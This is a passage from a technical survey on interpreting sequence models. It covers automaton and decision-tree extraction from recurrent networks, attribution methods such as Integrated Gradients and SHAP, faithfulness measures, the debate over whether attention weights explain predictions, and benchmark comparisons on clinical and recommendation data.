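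The result is readable only after simplification. Without that step, the program for summing the last five numbers has updates such as "b - c - d - e + x + 480". With it, five variables hold the last five numbers and the program adds them up.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark excluded tasks that the recurrent networks had not learned perfectly, so a network had learned each of the 30 tasks on which MIPS failed. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no short formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network used continuous quantities that do not fall into groups.

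### Extraction work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extracts finite-state transducers, which are automata that write an output string as they read an input string, for instance to turn a verb into its past tense. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports that transducers extracted from recurrent networks generalised well on two of three tasks and came close to the accuracy of transducers written by experts.

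*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles raw sensor readings by extracting lattice automata, in which one transition can cover a set of inputs, such as every temperature between 20 and 25 degrees. The method is passive, so it learns from recorded runs without sending the network new queries.

An extracted automaton can be checked directly when the task has a known solution. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses parity, for which the correct automaton has two states. Each distinct hidden state the network reaches becomes a state of the extracted automaton. There are 15 strings of up to three bits, including the empty one, so a network that stored each string separately would yield 15 states. Two strings that lead to exactly the same hidden state can safely share an automaton state, because the network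 will then produce the same outputs for both, whatever input follows.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars for nested structures such as brackets. Their method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers, so it also works on Transformers. An earlier method, VPL\*, queried the network only about strings with matching brackets and assumed that it rejected all others. On a Transformer trained to recognise matching brackets, this approach recovered exactly the correct grammar, with two rules.

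da Silva and Yovine then tested the same Transformer on strings with unmatched brackets. It accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 queries, about equally split between too many opening and too many closing brackets. This is not an error rate for typical inputs, because the learning algorithm chose the queries. On 15 targets that really were nested grammars, none of 24,228 similar queries produced a false alarm. The two-rule grammar was therefore faithful on well-formed strings and badly wrong about the others, and no test confined to well-formed strings could have revealed it.

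### An exactly equivalent tree

RENTT, the method in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, converts networks with piecewise linear activation functions into trees without any approximation. The most common such function is ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), so each unit is either off or passes its input through unchanged. For a given combination of on and off units, the whole network is a single linear formula. The tree tests the units one at a time, and each leaf holds the formula for one combination.

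Take a recurrent network with two units, a single input and a memory that starts at zero:

$$a_t = \max(0,\; x_t + 0.5\,b_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \max(0,\; a_{t-1} - x_t)$$

At the first step, unit a is on if $x_1$ is positive and unit b is on if it is negative. The tests at the second step depend on which of these happened:

| First input | Unit a is on at step 2 if | Unit b is on at step 2 if |
|---|---|---|
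| $x_1 > 0$ | $x_2 > 0$ | $x_2 < x_1$ |
| $x_1 < 0$ | $x_2 > 0.5\,x_1$ | $x_2 < 0$ |

Two of these tests compare inputs from different times, so they are oblique splits. If the network outputs a + b, the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ reach a leaf with the formula $x_2 + (x_1 - x_2)$, which correctly gives 2. By step $t$, a test can involve $t$ inputs.

The number of leaves also grows, because two units have four on-off combinations at each step. The tree can have up to 16 leaves after two steps and about a million after ten. Some combinations never occur, and only six of the 16 are possible here if we ignore ties, but each extra unit or step can still double the number of leaves.

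A tree can instead cover a single step, with the old memory as an input. For the two-unit network, this tree has at most four leaves at any sequence length, but it tests quantities such as $x_t + 0.5\,b_{t-1}$, which readers can't interpret until they work out what b stores. For 64 units, it could have 18 quintillion leaves. In either form, the tree is perfectly faithful to the network but about as hard to read. An ordinary LSTM also uses curved functions, which RENTT can only approximate with straight pieces, and more pieces mean more branches.

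Because direct reading is impractical, RENTT uses the formulas in the leaves to calculate how important each input is. Its developers treat these importances as ground truth and compare them with those from popular attribution methods. These include LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one case, and SHAP, which divides the difference from a baseline output among the inputs. Both gave different importances from RENTT, and the differences grew with the complexity of the problem. On tasks where the correct importances were known in advance, only RENTT matched them.

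The comparison is less decisive than the term "ground truth" suggests, because importance has more than one meaning. Suppose a network computes max(0, x - 1) and x is 3. In the leaf that applies, each extra unit of x adds 1 to the output. Measured from a baseline of x = 0, the output rises by 2, an average of about 0.67 per unit. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. RENTT's developers acknowledge that such a comparison can favour whichever definition the researcher prefers.

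### Training a network to need only a small tree

Extraction works best when the network happens to behave simply. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, encourage this during training by penalising a GRU if a decision tree needs many tests to imitate it. The network minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{average path length}$$

where the path length is the number of tests a case passes through in the tree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the bank's tree, applicants with a loan face one test, those with a low balance two, and the rest three. If these groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants, the average path length is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7.

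To calculate the penalty, Wu and colleagues fit a tree to the network's own predictions. Fitting a tree has no useful gradient, so they train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the GRU's weights and use the gradient of that estimate. They update the estimator every 25 passes through the data, which adds about 4% to the average training time on their speech task.

Their medical data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. They compare the penalty with two standard ones that simply keep the weights small:

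| Task | Path lengths compared | Gain in AUC from the tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 10 to 15 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| HIV, difficulty taking medication | 19 to 25 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The network can be simpler still if it only corrects a model that is already fairly readable. A GRU alone needed a path length of 60 to predict whether a sepsis patient needs mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88. When the GRU was combined with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each hour to one of a few states, it reached the same AUC with a path length of 28.

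These AUC figures are for the GRU, which remains opaque, and the tree is still a surrogate. On the medical tasks, the tree's predictions matched the network's in 81% to 93% of test cases. Even those percentages can overstate how well the tree imitates the network. If a network predicts death for 10% of patients, a tree that always predicts survival has a fidelity of 90%.

A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure, which led to hypotheses about missing variables. But fidelity was lower for this outcome than for any other, at 81%, so the odd predictions might come from the tree rather than the GRU. Someone would have to run those patients through the GRU to check this before looking for a flaw in the data.

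### Why no general test of equivalence exists

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no program can decide in every case whether a ReLU network that assigns probabilities to strings matches another model, even if that model is only a probabilistic automaton. Such a program would make all these extraction methods easier to trust.

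The proof relies on the fact that a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program. One memory number can store an unlimited stack of bits, for example by writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3 after the point in base 4. A stack with 1 on top of 0 becomes

$$s = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.8125$$

To read the top bit, the network computes 4s - 2 = 1.25 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. Two ReLU units can do this. To remove that bit, the network computes 4s - 2 × 1 - 1 = 0.25, the code for a stack containing only 0. Two such stacks can serve as the memory of a Turing machine.

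For any program, we can build a network that simulates it, one step per symbol. While the program runs, the network gives the same next-symbol probabilities as a trivial automaton, say 50% for "a" and 50% for the end of the string. If the program stops, the network changes these probabilities. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever. A general test of equivalence could then determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

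The theorem rules out a method that works for every network but still allows proofs about particular ones, such as the addition controllers of Papazov and colleagues. It also assumes unlimited precision. A real network with 64 memory values of 32 bits each has at most $2^{2048}$ states, so a computer could answer the question in principle, but checking that many states one by one is infeasible because the number has 617 digits.

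Showing that two models disagree is much easier than showing that they are equivalent, because one string on which they differ is enough. An exhaustive check can also cover every string up to a chosen length, which takes about 2.1 million runs for binary strings of up to 20 symbols.

For longer strings, random sampling gives a statistical guarantee. da Silva and Yovine accept the i-th proposed automaton only if it agrees with the network on

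$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

random samples. Here $\epsilon$ is the share of disagreement that they are willing to tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of approving an automaton that exceeds it. With a tolerance of 1% and a risk of 5%, the first proposal needs 369 samples. The required number rises with each proposal, because repeated attempts provide more chances to pass by luck.

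The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Just 1.6% of all strings of 20 brackets are balanced, so an automaton that rejects every string agrees with a perfect bracket checker on 98.4% of them and would be accepted at a 2% error tolerance. A useful test therefore needs samples that resemble the inputs the network will receive and a deliberate search for rare failures, like the one Weiss and colleagues used.

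## Attribution scores and attention weights as explanations

Someone affected by a decision usually needs an explanation of that decision rather than a tree or automaton that covers the whole network. Attribution methods give each input a score for its contribution to a particular output. The comparison between RENTT and other methods showed that importance has more than one meaning, so each method's scores depend on the definition it uses. Two common methods for sequence models are Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients, and SHAP, which can work from the model's outputs alone. Many people also read a network's attention weights as if they were attribution scores.

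### Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input moves slightly. It is misleading where the model's response has flattened out. In the sign-recall tree, the first number x enters the memory as tanh(37.63x). At x = -0.3 the slope is about 0.00000002, so the first number seems hardly to matter, although it determines the answer.

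*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to avoid this problem. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. With a baseline of 0, the line for the write to memory runs from 0 to -0.3 and passes through the steep part of the curve near zero. The first number's score is tanh(-11.29) - tanh(0) = -1.00, which is the whole stored value. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points.

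Integrated Gradients scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Two networks that compute the same function also receive the same scores, even if their weights differ. DeepLIFT, which needs less computation and passes differences from the baseline back through the network layer by layer, lacks this second property. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several lists of requirements single out Integrated Gradients. But each list fixes the type of method and the path in advance, so the choice still rests on assumptions. The user must also choose the baseline, such as a black image or a list of zeros in place of a word.

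Integrated Gradients cannot explain a hard tree directly. The output of the sign-recall tree is flat except where it jumps, so the gradients along the line from the baseline to the actual input are zero. Every input value therefore gets a score of 0, even when the output has changed from 0 to -1.

### Shapley values

SHAP needs no gradients. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the members, and the output is what they win together. For n inputs, the score of input i is

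$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all inputs, S is a set of inputs that are present, and v(S) is the model's output with only those inputs. The formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that input i makes when it arrives.

A model cannot run with an input missing, so v(S) has to put something in its place. Suppose it uses 0. In sign recall, only the first number and the trigger matter if the delay contains no noise. A model that treats 0 as positive, as the published tree does, gives these outputs at the last step:

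| Inputs present | First number is -0.3 | First number is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First number only | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger only | +1 | +1 |
| Both | -1 | +1 |

For -0.3, the trigger changes the output by +1 if it comes first and by -1 if it comes second, so its average score is 0. The first number changes the output by 0 or by -2, so its average score is -1. For 0.3, the trigger changes the output by +1 in either order, so it scores 1. The first number never changes the output, so it scores 0.

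The tree stores and reads the first number in the same way whether it is negative or positive, but these scores would lead a reader to think that the tree uses the number when it is negative and ignores it when it is positive. This asymmetry arises because the tree outputs +1 when it has nothing in memory, so zero isn't neutral here.

Now suppose that a missing first number is positive or negative with equal probability, while a missing trigger is still 0. With only the trigger present, the average output is 0 instead of +1. For -0.3, each input changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by -1 if it is added second, so both score -1/2. For 0.3, both score 1/2. These scores show that the answer needs both inputs, whichever sign the number has.

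Noise makes a zero baseline more misleading. Suppose the delay contains a single noise value of -0.01 and the first number is again -0.3. On the real sequence, the tree ignores the noise because its memory is already full. But when the first number is replaced by 0, the memory is still empty when the noise arrives, so the tree stores tanh(-0.376) = -0.36 and later outputs -1. The Shapley formula therefore gives the first number, the noise and the trigger -1/3 each. The noise gets a third of the credit even though it affects the output only in sequences that SHAP constructed. If the first number is replaced by realistic positive and negative values instead of 0, the noise scores 0.

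An attribution score is based on comparing the actual input with some alternative, called the baseline. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret the score.

### Inputs that vary together

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common ways to fill in missing inputs. Baseline SHAP uses one fixed value for each missing input. Interventional SHAP draws values at random without regard to the inputs that are present, and averages the outputs. Conditional SHAP draws only values that fit the inputs that are present.

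The two lending models from earlier, balance alone (A) and twice the income minus the balance (B), show what difference this makes. An applicant whose balance and income are both 1 gets these scores:

| Method | Model A: balance | Model A: income | Model B: balance | Model B: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 | -1 | 2 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interventional scores match the models' formulas, but they depend on imaginary applicants whose balance and income differ, which never happens in the lender's data. Conditional SHAP uses only realistic applicants, so it gives both models the same scores and credits income in model A, even though that model never uses it.

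Time series routinely raise the same problem because neighbouring values tend to be similar. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests this with a two-step series whose second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model forecasts from the second value alone. A second model adds a term that compares the two values but is always zero in the data, so both models make identical forecasts. KernelSHAP (the usual sampling version of SHAP), TimeSHAP (an extension of KernelSHAP) and Integrated Gradients all gave the earlier value a score of 0.00 for the first model, but 0.20, 0.11 and 0.20 respectively for the second.

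The paper counts those last scores as failures because the extra term has no effect on real data. That is right if the aim is to describe the model's behaviour on such data. But the model does compute with the earlier value, and an engineer would want to know that its forecasts would change if the pattern ever broke. Under the paper's criterion, an input has no direct influence if the other inputs already determine the forecast. Each of the two values determines the other, so the criterion also has the odd consequence that neither has any direct influence.

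### Scores for time steps

A hospital record with 20 measurements at each of 100 time steps has 2,000 values to score. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapted KernelSHAP to such sequences. It can treat each time step as a single feature, which leaves 100 features to score instead of 2,000. It can also score each measurement across all time steps, or score individual values.

To score time steps, TimeSHAP switches them on and off in many combinations and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs:

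$$f(h_x(z)) \approx w_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n z_n$$

Here $z_n$ is 1 if step n keeps its real values and 0 if background values replace them, $h_x$ builds the resulting sequence, and the weight $w_n$ is the step's score. The formula is a simple approximation of the model near one sequence. LIME fits the same kind of formula but uses a rule of thumb to set how much each altered sequence counts in the fit. KernelSHAP sets these amounts so that the resulting scores are Shapley values. With four steps, for example, an altered sequence that keeps the real values of one or three steps counts twice as much as one that keeps those of two.

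*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to models that produce an output at every step, explaining each output from the steps up to that point. In sign recall, this would give separate scores for the zeros during the delay and for the final answer.

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. For sequences that the network flagged as fraud, the latest event supplied 41% of the score on average, and older events mattered so little that 10% of the original length was enough. The client's age also received a high score, so the researchers compared error rates and found that the network wrongly flagged older clients more often. As in the study of pancreatic tissue, the evidence came from a separate measurement that the attribution had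 prompted.

### What the scores cannot show

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on the function of that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

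An example with a single input shows why. Suppose an applicant's income is 1 in standard units and the baseline is 0. One model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at her income, and keeps rising. Another model's output also starts at 0, but it rises to 0.75 at an income of 0.5 and then falls, passing through 0.5 at an income of 1. Any method that satisfies completeness must give income a score of 0.5 in both models, even though a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second.

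The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose someone has a rule for deciding, from the score alone, whether a model's output would rise or fall with income. Let p be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any model in which the output rises, and q its lowest chance for models in which it falls. Then

$$p + q \leq 1$$

and a coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof requires models flexible enough to bend away from the applicant's own case, which ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline that includes values some distance from that case. It does not apply to linear models, whose scores do show the direction.

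A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at detecting whether small changes in the input mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

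Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In sign recall, changing the first number from 0.3 to -0.3 and running the model again shows that the answer depends on that number, even though its Shapley value with a zero baseline is 0. A few runs with a higher income would likewise answer the applicant's question.

### How hard exact scores are to compute

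The Shapley formula sums over every set of inputs. For a string of 100 bits, that means about $6 \times 10^{29}$ sets for each score. Marzouk and colleagues show that for some readable models, including decision trees and weighted automata, exact baseline and interventional SHAP take polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate. A weighted automaton multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix for each symbol it reads, as DeepDFA does. Ordinary finite automata are a special case of weighted automata.

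The parity automaton illustrates the shortcut. Suppose missing bits become 0. The automaton's answer depends only on whether it ends in "even" or "odd", and the weight of a set depends only on its size. A program can therefore read the string once and record how many sets of each size lead to each state. For each score, it keeps a table of about 200 counts and updates it 100 times.

A recurrent network with ReLU units has no such small list of states. Marzouk and colleagues prove that even baseline SHAP is intractable for these networks in general. Interventional SHAP is NP-hard even when all inputs are independent. KernelSHAP instead estimates the scores by sampling, with no formal guarantee of how close they are to the exact ones.

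Some versions of SHAP are hard to compute even for readable models. Conditional SHAP is NP-hard for a single decision tree when the missing values come from a dataset. SHAP can still be easy to compute for tree ensembles that predict a number by adding up their trees' outputs, but it is hard for ensembles that classify, which matters for the ensembles that Marton and Schneider propose. The results for trees cover one pass from root to leaf, so they do not apply to Marton and Schneider's tree with memory when it processes a whole sequence, because it runs many times and carries continuous values between runs.

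### Measuring faithfulness

Two measures put numbers on the deletion tests mentioned earlier. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's prediction when researchers remove the highest-scoring inputs, and sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those inputs:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without top inputs})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{top inputs only})$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model predicts a 0.90 risk of death. If the predicted risk falls to 0.35 without the tenth of the measurements that the explanation ranks highest, and is 0.80 with only that tenth, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

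These tests have the same difficulty with missing inputs as the scores. For a first number of 0.3, SHAP with a zero baseline gave the trigger a score of 1 and the first number a score of 0. Replacing the trigger with 0 drops the tree's output from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is a perfect 1. Keeping only the trigger leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. The explanation passes both tests even though it gives a score of 0 to the number that the output depends on. Drawing the missing number at random would reveal the mistake, because the tree would output -1 half the time and sufficiency would average 1.

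Ismail, Gunady and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) by building 70 synthetic datasets. They knew which values carried the signal and could replace removed values with new ones from the same distribution. Attribution methods often found the right time steps but then gave nearly every measurement in those steps a high score. With an LSTM, removing the top-scoring values did not clearly reduce accuracy more than removing random ones.

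The methods whose selected inputs reduced accuracy most when removed were also usually the worst at finding the values that carried the signal. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the removed inputs mattered to the model, but not that the explanation found all the relevant inputs or excluded irrelevant ones. Known signals are also an imperfect standard, because a model may need only some of them. Ismail and colleagues got much better results by scoring time steps first and then the measurements within the important steps.

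### Tests on hospital data

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The researchers trained a recurrent model called StageNet, a version of it with an attention layer, and a Transformer. Each model predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, the researchers explained about 1,000 cases and ranked the methods by comprehensiveness × (1 - sufficiency). The example above would score 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495.

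| Method | Better than random scores | Better than Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method for Transformers | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies attention weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them, so a weight counts only if changing it would affect the prediction. It works only on models with attention, so it was tested on six combinations. It performed poorly only on the Transformer that predicted length of stay, which was less than half as accurate as the other two.

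LIME did worse than random scores in three of the nine combinations. Fan and colleagues ran it with 200 altered inputs per case. Using more might improve it but would take longer. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which was 36% faster than LIME.

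Fan and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP and LIME are computationally infeasible for such data is too strong for some uses. Three hundred hours for the cohort is about eight seconds per patient, which is fast enough for a doctor examining one prediction. The time matters when searching a whole population for patterns, and for that purpose Integrated Gradients was both faster and more faithful by the paper's measure.

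In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar order on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV with five other models. They replaced each removed value with the patient's nearest recorded value of the same measurement, which keeps the altered record realistic. Averaged over tasks, the comprehensiveness score ranged from 0.031 to 0.067 for Integrated Gradients, 0.009 to 0.029 for TimeSHAP, and 0.002 to 0.007 for random scores. The two-step method of Ismail and colleagues did slightly better than Integrated Gradients on all five models.

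Yeo and colleagues' own method scored highest on four of the five models. It breaks a model's internal numbers into recurring patterns, each with a set of measurements and a period of time, and then scores the patterns. Clinicians may find a pattern such as "respiratory failure" more useful than scores for single cells. However, a language model writes the pattern names, and the faithfulness score does not measure whether they fit.

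### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to explain a prediction without extra calculation, because they show how much the network drew on each position. If a heat map of the weights highlighted "waste" in a film review, a reader would naturally conclude that this word made the network classify the review as negative.

Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged that conclusion in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then apply attention to the hidden states. They first compared the attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both datasets.

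Next, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times. In many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when the network had originally put most of its weight on one word. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

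Jain and Wallace's experiments show that a heat map alone cannot establish that the highlighted words were responsible for the output. There were exceptions, such as when a network recognised diabetes in a patient's record. Shuffling the attention weights then usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words identify the disease reliably. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that the network might never produce the alternative weights itself.

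In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights separately for each text. A trained network computes these weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model, so the replacements do not show that any network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

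"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news topic dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes dataset. Shuffling the weights proves little if the network never relied on them, so the paper dropped its two news datasets.

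They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. The table shows its F1 scores with different weights:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
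| The LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| A network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a new network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For full film reviews, the new network matched the original's F1 score with an average difference in attention of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. So equally accurate networks can attend to quite different words, though Jain and Wallace's separate searches made this look easier than it is.

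The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, since a different model benefits from them. But a word can be useful for the task without being the reason for a particular network's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

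### Why shuffled weights can give the same answer

The sign-recall task shows how attention weights can highlight the wrong input. In the hand-built recurrent network from earlier, the hidden states during the delay are similar, and each contains the sign of the first number. If attention at the trigger put all its weight on the third step, the network could still answer correctly, but a heat map would highlight a step whose input was only noise.

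Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that the hidden states of trained LSTMs often point in similar directions. They measured how closely the states line up with their average, with 1 for identical directions. This measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, far above the values for random directions. When two hidden states are very similar, swapping their attention weights barely changes the weighted average. For example, with hidden states of (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of (0.99, 0.91), and swapping them gives (0.91, 0.99). With hidden states of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

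The heat maps were also implausible. In Yelp reviews of businesses, punctuation made up 11.0% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for similar hidden states. On film reviews, the penalty reduced similarity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights then changed predictions more, and people preferred the new heat maps in 72.3% of the Yelp examples.

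Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed the same weakness by keeping each hidden state close to the word at its position. One of their methods penalizes the squared distance between the two. Another also trains the network to predict masked words, so that it has to retain information about individual words. They consider it a good sign if shuffling the attention weights worsens a model's predictions, because fewer other sets of weights could then produce the same output.

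Both remedies change how the network trains, so they cannot make attention weights a better explanation of a network already in use. They make attention somewhat more interpretable by design, but the network still computes its hidden states from the whole text in ways that nobody can follow.

### Attention in recommendation models

Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, tested ten attribution methods on models that use a person's history to predict what they will watch. They sorted the steps in each history by score and divided them into groups of about 5%. They then removed one group at a time and recorded the average predicted probability. If the scores are faithful, removing high-scoring groups should lower the probability most.

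Suppose three groups have average scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65. The correlation between scores and probabilities is -1, the best possible result. If the probabilities were in the opposite order, the correlation would be positive and the explanation would be anti-faithful, because it would rank the least important steps highest.

The table compares attention tracing, which combines the raw attention weights from all layers, with gradient-weighted attention. The video task uses histories of 100 or 1,000 steps, and the film task uses 200. SASRec and BERT4Rec are Transformers designed for recommendation.

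| Model and method | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | -0.951 |
| Plain Transformer, gradient-weighted | -0.825 | -0.308 | -0.986 |
| SASRec, attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | -0.032 |
| SASRec, gradient-weighted | -0.948 | -0.983 | -0.904 |
| BERT4Rec, attention tracing | -0.746 | -0.529 | -0.944 |
| BERT4Rec, gradient-weighted | -0.881 | -0.923 | -0.961 |

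With the same plain design, attention tracing was almost perfectly faithful on films but almost perfectly anti-faithful on videos, and a reader could not tell which case applied from the heat maps alone. Integrated Gradients, which Pandey and colleagues applied to a convolutional network, scored between -0.908 and -0.972 on the three tasks. TimeSliver, a model that produces its own scores for each step, was almost as good at -0.841 to -0.961.

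Gradient-weighted attention did much worse on the plain Transformer when histories were 1,000 steps long. Pandey and colleagues say this is because attention spreads over long histories, which makes the weights nearly equal. Length cannot be the whole reason, because SASRec and BERT4Rec also use attention and scored below -0.92 at the same length. The plain Transformer's scores also varied irregularly with length, from -0.946 at 300 steps to -0.368 at 500 and -0.666 at 750.

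The benchmark handles missing steps more carefully than most. A model trained only on complete histories can produce strange outputs when steps are removed, so Pandey and colleagues trained a second model on histories with 5% of the steps missing and used it to measure the probabilities. But the scores come from the original model. Two equally accurate models can rely on different steps, so a faithful explanation of the original could fail the test. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that the steps matter for the task than that the original model used them.

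## What readable design costs in accuracy

Attribution scores and attention weights can mislead people about an opaque model, so a readable model would be the obvious choice if it made no more mistakes. Rudin's evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns. Marton and Schneider's tree with memory matched an LSTM, but only on easy synthetic tasks. Comparisons on real recordings are a better test, but several of the best-known kinds don't include a readable model.

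### A comparison on wearable sensors

*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on two tasks. The first was to tell whether a person was lying down or stepping, using 30-second recordings of heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature. The second was to detect convulsive seizures in 37 patients with epilepsy, using 60-second recordings of the same signals plus movement.

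| System | Input | Readable? | Lying or stepping | Seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (first task), Transformer (second task) | Raw signals | no | 99.0% | 87.8% |
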